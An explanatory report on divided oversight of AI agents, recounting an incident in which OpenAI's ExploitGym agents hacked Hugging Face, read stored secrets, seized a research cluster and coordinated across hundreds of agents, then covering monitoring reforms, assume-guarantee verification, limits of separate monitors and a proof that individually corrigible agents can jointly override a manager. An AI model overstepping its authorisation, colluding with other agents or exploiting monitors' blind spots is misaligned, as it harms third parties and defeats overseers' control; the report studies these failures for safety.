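Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data. The evidence was split between OpenAI, which held the records of its agents' activity, and Hugging Face, which held the traces they had left on its servers.

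On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about unusual use of accounts connected with the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody had yet linked this activity to Hugging Face.

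That link emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials in an account at a third company where the agents had stored files. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the same storage account and the internet address of OpenAI's package store. Each company had held part of the proof, and one exchange was enough to put it together. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

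### How far divided oversight was to blame

A rival explanation is that OpenAI had switched off its safeguards. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It also left out auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out.

OpenAI later ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. This suggests that much of the harm was misconduct by individual agents, visible in their own logs, and not a true interaction harm. The agents' reasoning was sometimes explicit, as when one described its part in the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and considered going ahead anyway.

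These tests probably make the monitors look better than they would have been in use. OpenAI calls the auto-review results preliminary. It ran the reviewer on records it already knew contained attacks, and it gives no figure for false alarms. It also states that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it has since improved its monitoring techniques with the benefit of hindsight. The classifier results are even weaker evidence. ExploitGym consists of hacking, so the classifiers would have flagged ordinary work on it and might not have distinguished an agent doing its task from one attacking another company.

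An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June the alarm worked and the responders understood where it came from, but the run continued. More alarms of the same kind could have led to the same response.

Monitors that each watched one agent would also have missed how serious the situation was. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. METR judges that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent's log might show only that it had cheated and ended up on another company's servers. Someone had to read the board or compare many logs to discover that hundreds of agents were dividing up the work.

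Missing monitors therefore best explain the silence between 8 and 13 July, and divided knowledge best explains why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July without addressing the cooperation between agents. The two explanations overlap because OpenAI had divided its monitoring by type of work and monitored evaluations less. The decision of 27 June may have had neither cause.

### What OpenAI changed

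OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and, on 25 July, stopped all use of the model that had driven the attack. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that was still running.

To close the coverage gap, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the work requires, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers, from probes of a model's internal activity to an investigation, followed by a human response.

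OpenAI's new rules address the responsibility gap by setting out who must act. For the most severe alerts, the monitoring system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, the responders apparently needed to justify stopping the run. A rule like this would have made pausing the default unless they could show that the alarm was false. The company is also specifying which teams must join a response and who decides whether to stop a run or approve restarting it.

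There is some evidence that the new arrangements work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI had not done this in May, when a team noticed forbidden internet access. But the September case involved only one model's conduct, so it did not test whether OpenAI can now recognise a harm whose signs are spread across many agents' logs.

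OpenAI can also stop its models faster. EconoTimes reports that a system called Control Room halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and that output from the most capable research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. The 35 seconds are not directly comparable to the five and a half hours of 19 July, because they are counted from the order, and most of the delay on 19 July may have come before anyone gave an order.

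OpenAI has published less about how it will bring split evidence together. Its August plan makes unauthorised coordination between agents or runs a reason to escalate, and it brings specialists in security, safety and alignment into one response process. This shared process could prevent a repeat of early July, when the people making repairs were not told about the board. But the plan does not assign any monitor to compare runs, so coordination between them could go unnoticed and never be escalated.

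Outsiders are now examining OpenAI's oversight too. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that its agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. The same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. METR could not examine the safeguards in the summer, so these assessments may provide the first outside evidence of whether the new monitoring works.

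## When do separate checks guarantee that the whole system is safe?

Separate checks guarantee that a whole system is safe when the requirements they enforce meet three conditions. Each component must meet its requirement as long as its surroundings behave as assumed, the other components' requirements must cover those assumptions, and all the requirements together must rule out the harm. In the overloaded database example, every monitor enforced a limit, but nobody had checked whether the database could handle the combined load that ten such limits allowed. Computer scientists have studied this kind of check since the early 1980s and have proved when it works.

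### Checking one component at a time

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement in every possible run. In one common form, model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Each added component multiplies the number of states, so ten components with ten states each can have up to ten billion combined states. Compositional verification avoids this by checking the components separately and then combining the results. Engineers divide verification, much as companies divide oversight, because the whole is too large to examine at once.

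Few components behave well in every environment. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, give the example of a circuit that expects each input wire to carry a 0 or a 1. If a wire carries a voltage halfway between, the circuit may not produce a valid output. A useful promise therefore has to state what it depends on. The usual notation is

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

and it means "under assumption A, component M guarantees G". Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, define it more exactly: whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, that system must also satisfy G. Reasoning with such statements is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

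Several researchers developed the idea for different kinds of program. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Misra and Chandy used a pair of assertions to specify each process in a network where processes communicate only through messages. Cliff Jones published a version for parallel programs in 1983. Soon afterwards Amir Pnueli expressed assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, a language for statements about what is always true or eventually becomes true.

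The simplest rule for combining two components runs in one direction:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨G⟩

Here "true" means that the component needs no assumption, and ‖ means that the two components run together. Suppose M₁ is an agent that files correct expense reports as long as the exchange rates it reads are less than a day old, and M₂ is a service that always supplies rates less than a day old. If one team checks the agent and another checks the service, the reports will be correct even though nobody has examined the two together. But both teams must use the same A. If A is written as "the rates are current" and the service's team takes "current" to mean less than a week old, both checks can succeed and the reports can still be wrong.

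### Promises that depend on each other

Components often depend on each other. Component A guarantees something as long as B behaves correctly, and B guarantees something as long as A does. Concluding that both will behave correctly looks like circular reasoning, and sometimes it is.

Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with two processes. One controls a number c, the other controls a number d, and each keeps setting its own number to the current value of the other. Both numbers start at 0. Each process guarantees that its own number is always 0 as long as the other number is always 0. It is circular to conclude from these two guarantees that both numbers stay at 0 forever, but here the conclusion is correct.

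It is correct because somebody would have to be the first to break a promise. In an earlier paper, Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, give "as long as" an exact meaning. If the surroundings satisfy the assumption through step n, the component must satisfy its guarantee through step n + 1, for every n starting from 0. The proof then goes one step at a time:

1. Before anything has happened, no assumption has failed, so both components must keep their promises in the first step.
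2. If both have kept their promises through step n, each one's assumption has held through step n.
3. Each must therefore keep its promise through step n + 1, and the same argument then applies to the next step.

The extra step matters when two components each promise to behave correctly if the other does. With an ordinary "if", both could misbehave at the same moment without violating their contracts, because each one's assumption would be false. Under Abadi and Lamport's definition, both would have violated their contracts, because neither assumption had failed before that moment.

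The argument works only for safety properties, which are promises that can be broken only at a definite moment. It fails for liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. Suppose the promises for the same two processes are that c and d, respectively, eventually become 1. Each process copies the other's value, so it would keep its promise if the other did, but both values stay at 0 for ever. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission", because there is no moment at which either process first went wrong. Two agents that each wait for the other's reply before sending their own are stuck in the same way.

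A deadline often repairs this. If each process must reach 1 by step 10, any breach of the promise happens at a definite moment, so the promise becomes a safety property. The copying processes still do nothing, but checking either one alone now exposes the fault. Nothing has gone wrong by step 9, so the process must reach 1 at step 10 even though the other number is still 0, and a process that only copies cannot do that.

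Abadi and Lamport's composition theorem extends the rule to any number of components. For safety properties, it roughly requires two checks besides those of each component. The components' guarantees, together with the system's assumptions about the outside world, must imply every component's assumption, and they must also imply the guarantee wanted from the whole system. As of 1994, Abadi and Lamport had applied the theorem only to toy examples.

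### The database with promises that fit together

An assumption and a guarantee written down as a pair for one component are called a contract. The ten teams that share a database able to serve 100 requests a second could agree to these:

- **Each team** guarantees at most 10 requests a second, as long as replies are prompt.
- **The database** guarantees prompt replies, as long as the total is at most 100 requests a second.

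The ten guarantees add up to 10 × 10 = 100, the total the database assumes. Each team, in turn, assumes the database's guarantee. These are all safety properties, so the circular rule applies. If every component keeps its contract, the database never becomes overloaded.

This also keeps the evidence of an overload from being split across monitors. With the original alarm level of 20, the teams could overload the database unnoticed. The total can now exceed 100 only if at least one team exceeds its limit of 10, which that team's own monitor can detect. The limits are rigid, however, so a team may not send 12 requests a second even when the other nine are idle.

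*Assume-guarantee reasoning with local specifications* (2012) applies similar reasoning to a real network mechanism, congestion control, which adjusts how fast computers send data. It analyses whether each sender settles at a steady rate and uses that to derive the stability of the whole network for any number of senders. Earlier model checking of such systems had mostly verified one network layout at a time.

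### How an outside shock breaks the circle

The proof does not cover outside events that break a promise. Suppose each team sends 9 new requests a second, 90 in total. For one second, a hardware fault cuts the database's capacity from 100 requests to 50, so 40 go unanswered. The database then recovers completely. The table compares agents that resend each unanswered request once in the next second with agents that send two copies to be safe.

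| Second | Capacity | Sent, one copy | Unanswered | Sent, two copies | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fault) | 50 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 30 | 170 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 230 | 130 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 350 | 250 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 590 | 490 |

With one copy, the spare capacity of 10 requests a second clears the backlog. With two copies, the number of unanswered requests doubles each second, minus the 10 that the spare capacity handles. The backlog then clears if the fault left fewer than 10 requests unanswered, but grows without limit if it left more than 10, even though the database is working again.

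After the first second, nobody is breaking a contract. The teams promised to stay under 10 requests a second only as long as replies were prompt, and replies are now late. The database's contract guarantees prompt replies only for totals up to 100, and the total is higher. The database's monitor would record one violation, in second 0, and monitors that check only for breaches of contract would raise no further alerts while the overload grew.

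The teams can prevent this by dropping their assumption. If each team guarantees at most 10 requests a second *including retries*, however slow the replies are, the total never exceeds 100 and the one-way rule is enough. After the fault, the teams would send 90 new requests and 10 old ones each second and clear the backlog in four seconds. Teams should therefore attach as few conditions as possible to promises about retries and other responses to trouble, because people need those promises most when something has gone wrong.

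Some promises have to depend on assumptions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes "robust contracts" for these, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount instead of cancelling it. For example, a team might promise to send at most 10 requests a second when replies are prompt and at most 11 when they are slightly late. Such contracts require a way to measure how far behaviour has strayed from the assumption. This is easy for delays and request rates, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable measure for the meaning of a language model's plans.

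### Replacing one component without rechecking the rest

Contracts are also useful when components change, as AI agents do whenever a developer updates the underlying model. In *Contracts for System Design* (2018), Albert Benveniste and colleagues set out a general theory in which refinement is a central idea. A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A component that meets the new contract can then replace one that met the old contract without rechecking the whole system.

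For example, a team's old agents send at most 10 requests a second as long as replies arrive within one second. Its new agents send at most 8 a second as long as replies arrive within two seconds. The new contract allows slower replies and sets a lower limit on traffic, so it refines the old one, and the other nine teams don't need to know about the change. If the new agents sent at most 8 requests a second but needed replies within half a second, the new contract would not refine the old one, and someone would have to check whether the database could reply that fast.

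Contracts suit divided oversight well because a company can let a supplier change its agents freely within agreed limits without reading the supplier's logs. But contracts protect only against the harms they cover. For example, a contract about request rates does not limit what the new agents write in a shared document.

### Where assumptions come from

For a long time, people had to write assumptions by hand, which was slow. If an assumption is too weak, the component can't guarantee anything useful, and if it is too strong, it may not hold in the real system. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the search with a standard learning algorithm called L*. The algorithm proposes an assumption, and a model checker tests whether it is strong enough for M₁ and whether M₂ satisfies it. If a test fails, the checker returns a run as a counterexample, which either exposes a real fault in the system or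 helps the algorithm improve the assumption. For safety properties of finite-state systems, the process always ends with a proof or a real fault.

In their small example, one component takes in an item and sends it on, and another delivers the item and acknowledges it. Each item must be delivered before the next comes in. The algorithm's first guess allowed the second component to acknowledge an item without delivering it, and the checker found a run in which a new item then came in before the previous one was delivered. The next guess required delivery before acknowledgement, and it passed both tests.

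Language models can now propose assumptions too. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to write a contract for each function in a program, and a conventional checker then tests each contract. In the paper's worked example, a function reads four bytes of memory from an address it receives. The model first assumed only that the address was not empty. The checker found a case with fewer than four readable bytes, so the model tightened the assumption, and the checker then proved the function safe.

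Every existing caller in that program supplied four readable bytes, but nothing required new callers to do so. Groups of agents probably rely on many unwritten assumptions of this kind. For example, ten teams may have stayed under 10 requests a second by habit, without anyone noting that the database depended on it. An eleventh team with different habits might then exceed that rate.

### Does splitting make checking cheaper?

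The evidence that checking a system in parts saves work is weaker than the theory might suggest. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tested a set of systems and properties, dividing each system into two parts in every possible way. They generated the assumptions automatically, used two verification programs, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. They called the results "discouraging". The divided method could verify a larger system than checking the whole at once in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger.

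Păsăreanu and colleagues reported in the same year that learning assumptions can make verification "significantly more scalable". The two findings are compatible, and Cobleigh co-authored both papers. Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to selected case studies and noted that it works best when the interfaces between components are small. Cobleigh and colleagues tried every two-way split, including those that no engineer would choose. Together the studies suggest that most ways of dividing a system do little to make verification more scalable, though a few help a lot.

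An assumption must describe everything about the rest of the system that matters to the component. If the two parts interact a lot, the assumption can become nearly as complicated as the part it stands for. In another example by Păsăreanu and colleagues, a server shares one resource between two clients. The algorithm learned an assumption with eight states when it considered every message between them, although a much smaller one was enough. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, also found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified models of the components.

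Recent results are somewhat more encouraging. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, search for a condition on each component that stays true at every step, so that together the conditions prove the whole system safe. In two case studies, they found evidence that this was more efficient than searching for a single condition for the whole system. Checking components separately can also find faults that a check of the whole system would miss. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu found a component of a NASA system that did not match its design, even though the mismatch did not break the requirement for the whole system.

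These studies measure computing effort on exact models of software, so they do not show how much effort divided monitoring of AI agents would take. They do give a reason to divide monitoring where the agents on each side interact little. Ten teams that share only a request limit are easy to check separately. If their agents also edit the same files and read each other's messages, each check may need such detailed assumptions about the other teams that checking everything together would be simpler.

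### Guarantees that hold most of the time

No one can promise that a language-model agent will always follow a rule, but a developer may be able to estimate how often it does. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 99.9% chance of following its rule on a given day. The probability that at least one agent breaks its rule is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of doing so, 100 × 0.1% = 10%. So all 100 follow their rules with probability at least 90%.

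This bound does not require the agents to fail independently. It also holds under circular dependence, provided that the 0.1% is each agent's chance of breaking its guarantee *while its assumption still holds*. If anything goes wrong, some agent must have been the first to break its guarantee, and its assumption held until then. But the bound weakens quickly with time. Over 30 days it guarantees nothing. If the agents and days are independent, the probability that no agent breaks its guarantee in that time is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

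When agents fail together, days with no failures become more likely, but so do days with many. If the 100 agents fail independently, all keep their guarantees on a given day with probability 90.5%. If they run on the same model and always fail together, the probability rises to 99.9%, but on the remaining days all 100 fail at once. Suppose the system can absorb up to five simultaneous failures. With independent agents, six or more fail on the same day about once in a billion days. With agents that always fail together, this happens about once in a thousand days.

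Bensalem and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to a single agent with three layers of checks. Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents of three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and policies before the robot starts. The second checks whether the robot may act under present conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls speed and force during movement. If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. If each layer holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%.

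Bensalem and colleagues note that when one model underlies several layers, shared failures make such bounds too pessimistic but still valid. This is true when safety requires every layer to hold, but it is no reassurance when one layer is a backup for another. If an agent errs once in 1,000 actions and its monitor misses one error in 1,000, one error per million actions gets through when the two fail independently, but up to one per 1,000 when they share blind spots.

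The probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step of a language-model agent depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods for independent samples don't apply. Developers must also repeat the measurements whenever the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues limit their framework to single agents. They say the most important unfinished work is to extend it to several agents, which would mean covering the messages the agents send one another.

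### Agents without an exact specification

A more basic objection to using these methods for AI agents is that a proof of ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ needs an exact description of M, and nobody has one for a language model. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and on input wording that no engineer can list in advance.

The usual answer is to enforce the promise at the interface, where the agent's actions start to affect other things. A simple gate in front of the database can hold back a team's eleventh request in any second. The component to check, M, is then the agent together with its gate, and ⟨true⟩ M ⟨at most 10 requests a second⟩ holds whatever the agent does, provided that every request passes through the gate. An engineer can verify the gate completely because it only counts requests.

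Several tools for language-model agents work roughly this way. According to Bensalem and colleagues, AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs, prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in over 90% of cases. Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account record, achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline tests. Agent Behavioral Contracts requires a contract to hold with a stated probability over a stated number of steps. It detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed.

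But enforcing rules on single actions may achieve much less than these figures suggest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that run-time enforcement was the most mature method, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, the software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. A gate can enforce a safety property by refusing actions, but it cannot ensure that an agent completes its task.

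Someone also has to write the right rule. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Stronger models may do better, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty. Even so, a gate that perfectly enforces the wrong rule is dangerous because it will record full compliance.

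Separate checks work well for rules about counts, permissions and the order of actions, because a gate can check these from the traffic that passes through it. They work badly when a violation depends on what other agents have done or on what the traffic means. For example, ten gates can keep a database's load below 100 requests a second, but without further information they cannot detect whether ten individually harmless answers together reveal a customer's illness.

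### Agents that accept correction only when alone

A group of agents can lack some desirable properties that each agent has on its own. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In their model, an agent may act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure what the human wants often does best to wait, because the human can stop a harmful action.

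In the paper's example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a manager can stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget and gets 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly. The table gives each agent's expected value, with agent 1's figure first.

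| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other campaign is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so each passes a test of corrigibility on its own. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03), and neither gains by going back to waiting. Both therefore override the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited. Each agent launches because, if it waited, the manager could run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

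Assume-guarantee reasoning explains why the separate tests were not enough. They established ⟨the other agent is off⟩ M ⟨M waits⟩, meaning that M waits if the other agent is off. But the other agent guarantees at most that it will wait, not that it will be off, so nothing in the system ensures that the assumption holds.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove when separate tests are enough. If the value of the agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values, any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible as a group. The other agents' contributions are then the same whatever one agent chooses, so they don't affect its decision. Even a small departure from this condition can change an agent's decision. With a standard deviation of 1 and the example's manager, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 waits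 when alone. But if running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15 and the other agent launches, the first agent expects its own launch to be worth 0.55 and no longer waits.

This is a mathematical result about idealised agents, and it does not show how often language models behave this way. The agents decide at the same moment, cannot communicate and do not learn from one another. The result also depends on the manager making mistakes, since an agent would never do worse by waiting for a manager who always chose the best option.

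Designers may be able to avoid the problem by making agents obey regardless of such calculations. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends a corrigibility guarantee to agents that create other agents, and requires every agent they create to respect shutdown commands. The probability of a violation stays bounded if the agents' learned values and planning are accurate enough. This suits a family of agents from one designer better than agents from companies without a shared design. A gate is a simpler remedy when the action passes through a system that people control. If the advertising platform refuses any campaign without the manager's approval, neither agent can launch first, whatever it expects the other to do.

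## Which harms can separate monitors not detect, however good they are?

Separate monitors cannot detect a harm if each monitor sees the same things, equally often, whether or not the harm occurs. Such a harm is visible only in how different agents' actions relate to each other, which a monitor that watches one agent cannot observe.

For example, a company has two backup servers, and a different agent maintains each one. Every night, each agent takes its server offline in an early or a late slot. Normally the agents choose different slots, so one server is always running. Agent A takes the early slot on half of these nights and the late slot on the rest. After a fault in their shared calendar, both agents choose the same slot, again early half the time and late half the time, so both servers are down at once.

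Each agent's monitor sees only which slot its own agent chose. Agent A's monitor sees "early" on half of the normal nights and half of the faulty nights, and the same is true of agent B's monitor. Neither can therefore do better than chance at telling faulty nights from normal ones, and years of records would not help if the choices on different nights are independent. But a monitor that sees both choices can always tell by checking whether they match.

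Separate monitors also could not have detected that the ten teams' database loads rose and fell together, because each team's own traffic looked the same whether or not the loads were correlated.

### A limit that applies to every monitor

A monitor's true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases in which it raises an alarm, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which it does. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a perfect true-positive rate but is useless, so a better measure is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This difference is 0 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

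The largest possible difference depends on how much the monitor's view changes when there is a harm. Let P(x) be the probability that the monitor receives the view x in a harmful case, and Q(x) the probability that it receives x in a harmless case. The total variation distance between P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if every view is equally likely in both cases, and 1 if no view can occur in both. For any monitor,

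true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

The proof takes four steps:

1. The monitor can use only what it receives, so we can describe it completely by a(x), the probability that it raises an alarm when its view is x. Its true-positive rate is Σ a(x)P(x) and its false-positive rate is Σ a(x)Q(x).
2. The difference is therefore Σ a(x)[P(x) − Q(x)].
3. This sum is largest when a(x) is 1 wherever P(x) is greater than Q(x), and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the sum of all the positive differences between P and Q.
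4. P and Q each add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel. The positive ones therefore make up half of the total absolute difference, which is TV(P, Q).

In the server example, each monitor sees "early" and "late" with probability ½ on both faulty and normal nights, so the distance is ½(0 + 0) = 0. A monitor that sees both agents observes only early–early and late–late on faulty nights, and only early–late and late–early on normal nights, each with probability ½. The distance is then ½(½ + ½ + ½ + ½) = 1.

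Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the faulty calendar favours the early slot, so that both agents go early on 70% of faulty nights and late on 30%. The distance for agent A's monitor is then ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Its best rule is to raise an alarm whenever agent A goes early, which catches 70% of faults but gives a false alarm on 50% of normal nights. If one night in 100 is faulty, the monitor would raise 70 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones over 10,000 nights.

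A weak signal becomes useful if it lasts. Suppose the fault affects every night for 30 nights, and the choices on different nights are independent. A monitor that raises an alarm if agent A went early at least 19 times would catch 84% of faulty periods and give a false alarm in 10% of normal ones. But if the distance for each night is exactly 0, watching more nights doesn't help, because there is no signal to accumulate.

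Pooling most of the records may not help either. Suppose ten agents can each flip a switch that turns backups on or off. The switch starts on, and each agent flips it once or not at all, so the backups end up on if the total number of flips is even. If all the combinations of flips that lead to a given outcome are equally likely, any nine agents' logs look like nine fair coin tosses whether the backups end up on or off. Even pooled, those nine logs would give no information about whether the backups are on, although a single sensor on the switch would show it.

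### When one monitor can be certain

Engineers who diagnose faults in factories and networks usually ask the stricter question of whether a monitor's record proves that a fault has occurred. They model every possible run of the system, usually as a finite-state machine, which is a diagram with a limited number of states and labelled steps between them. No monitor records the fault itself, and each records only some of the other events. A record proves that a fault has occurred if no fault-free run could have produced it.

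*Coordinated decentralized protocols for failure diagnosis of discrete event systems* (Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 2000) proposed three ways to divide this work among several monitors. In one, the monitors communicate neither with each other nor with a coordinator, as *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) explains. *Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems* (Qiu and Kumar, 2006) introduced the term "codiagnosability" for the condition under which this works. A system is codiagnosable if there is a fixed number n such that, within n steps of any fault, at least one monitor can determine with certainty that the fault occurred.

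Suppose a billing system normally sends one invoice and then any number of reminders. After a hidden fault, it sends two invoices and then reminders. One monitor records invoices and the other records reminders. The system is codiagnosable because the invoice monitor can detect the fault with certainty at the second invoice, even though the reminder monitor can never detect it.

A monitor can still become certain of a fault too late to prevent the harm. An earlier paper, *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* (Qiu and Kumar, 2005), also requires a monitor to detect the fault before the system becomes unsafe. The billing example has the same structure as one in that paper. The system fails this requirement if the second invoice is itself the harm, but meets it if the harm begins only with the next reminder.

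The two backup servers are not codiagnosable, because whatever slot a monitor sees, a normal night could have produced the same record.

A single monitor that can detect every fault can also confirm that there has been none, but dividing the work separates these two abilities. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), gives an example that amounts to this. Every fault switches on a warning light in one of two rooms, and each room has its own monitor. Whenever a fault occurs, one of the monitors sees the light, so the system is codiagnosable. But when a room is dark, its monitor cannot rule out a fault, because the light may be on in the other room. Silence from one monitor is therefore weak evidence that there has been no fault, even if the monitors together would catch every fault.

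### Preventing a harm that no monitor can detect

Controllers can block events as well as observe them. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) asks when several controllers, each with a limited view and limited powers, can enforce a rule about the whole system. The key condition is co-observability. Whenever a permitted run could continue with a forbidden event, at least one controller must be able to block that event without also blocking it in a run that looks the same to that controller but where the event is allowed.

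The backup server example also fails this condition. Suppose agent A chooses its slot first, and a gate that sees only agent B's requests must prevent a clash. B's request for the early slot is correct if A chose the late slot, but harmful if A chose the early one. The gate cannot tell these cases apart, so it can only allow both or block both.

Separate gates can still prevent the outage if the company accepts a stricter rule that always gives agent A the early slot and agent B the late one. Each gate then needs to check only its own agent's requests, and the servers are never down together. The company can no longer swap the slots, but it also no longer has to detect a clash. This is an assume-guarantee contract, and it shows that separate controls can easily prevent some harms that separate monitors can't detect.

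### What an algorithm can determine in advance

Before relying on separate monitors, an engineer would like a program that determines from a model of the system whether they will be enough. Whether such a program can exist depends on what the monitors share. The table assumes that finite-state machines describe both the possible runs and the acceptable ones.

| Question about a given system | What the monitors share | Can an algorithm always answer? |
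|---|---|---|
| Does some monitor become certain of every fault within a fixed number of steps? | Nothing | Yes |
| Can some monitor always tell whether a run was good or bad? | Nothing | Yes |
| Can separate controllers enforce exactly the given rule, if any one of them may block an event? | Nothing | Yes |
| Do the monitors' complete records always settle whether a run was good or bad? | Everything except the order of events in different records | No, with two or more monitors |
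| Can one-bit reports settle it, if the verdict depends only on whether the two bits differ? | One bit each | No |

The algorithms that exist can be slow. The cost of Qiu and Kumar's test for codiagnosability grows in proportion to

|X| × |Y|ᵐ⁺¹ × |Σ|ᵐ⁺¹

where |X| is the number of states in the system, |Y| the number in the description of fault-free behaviour, |Σ| the number of kinds of event, and m the number of monitors. With 50 states in that description and 20 kinds of event, each added monitor multiplies the cost by 1,000. Cassez proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems.

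The second question in the table comes from *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021). One of the paper's examples can describe a purchasing department where each order should lead to one payment, but extra payments sometimes follow at the end. One monitor records orders and the other records payments. After one order and two payments, the first monitor's record fits a correct run with one order, and the second monitor's record fits a correct run with two orders. Neither monitor can detect the extra payment from its own record, but comparing the two totals would reveal it.

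Whether a harm can escape detection is harder to determine when the monitors share more. In *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, Tripakis (2001) studied monitors that keep complete records and send them to a central judge after the run. The judge can go wrong only if a good run and a bad run leave the same set of records. Tripakis proved that checking for such a pair is undecidable with two or more monitors, meaning no algorithm answers correctly for every system.

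The proof uses a puzzle about tiles that each have one word on the top edge and another on the bottom. The puzzle is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same word along both edges. For example, if tile 1 has "a" on top and "ab" on the bottom, and tile 2 has "bc" on top and "c" on the bottom, then tile 1 followed by tile 2 spells "abc" along both edges. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can solve this puzzle for every set of tiles.

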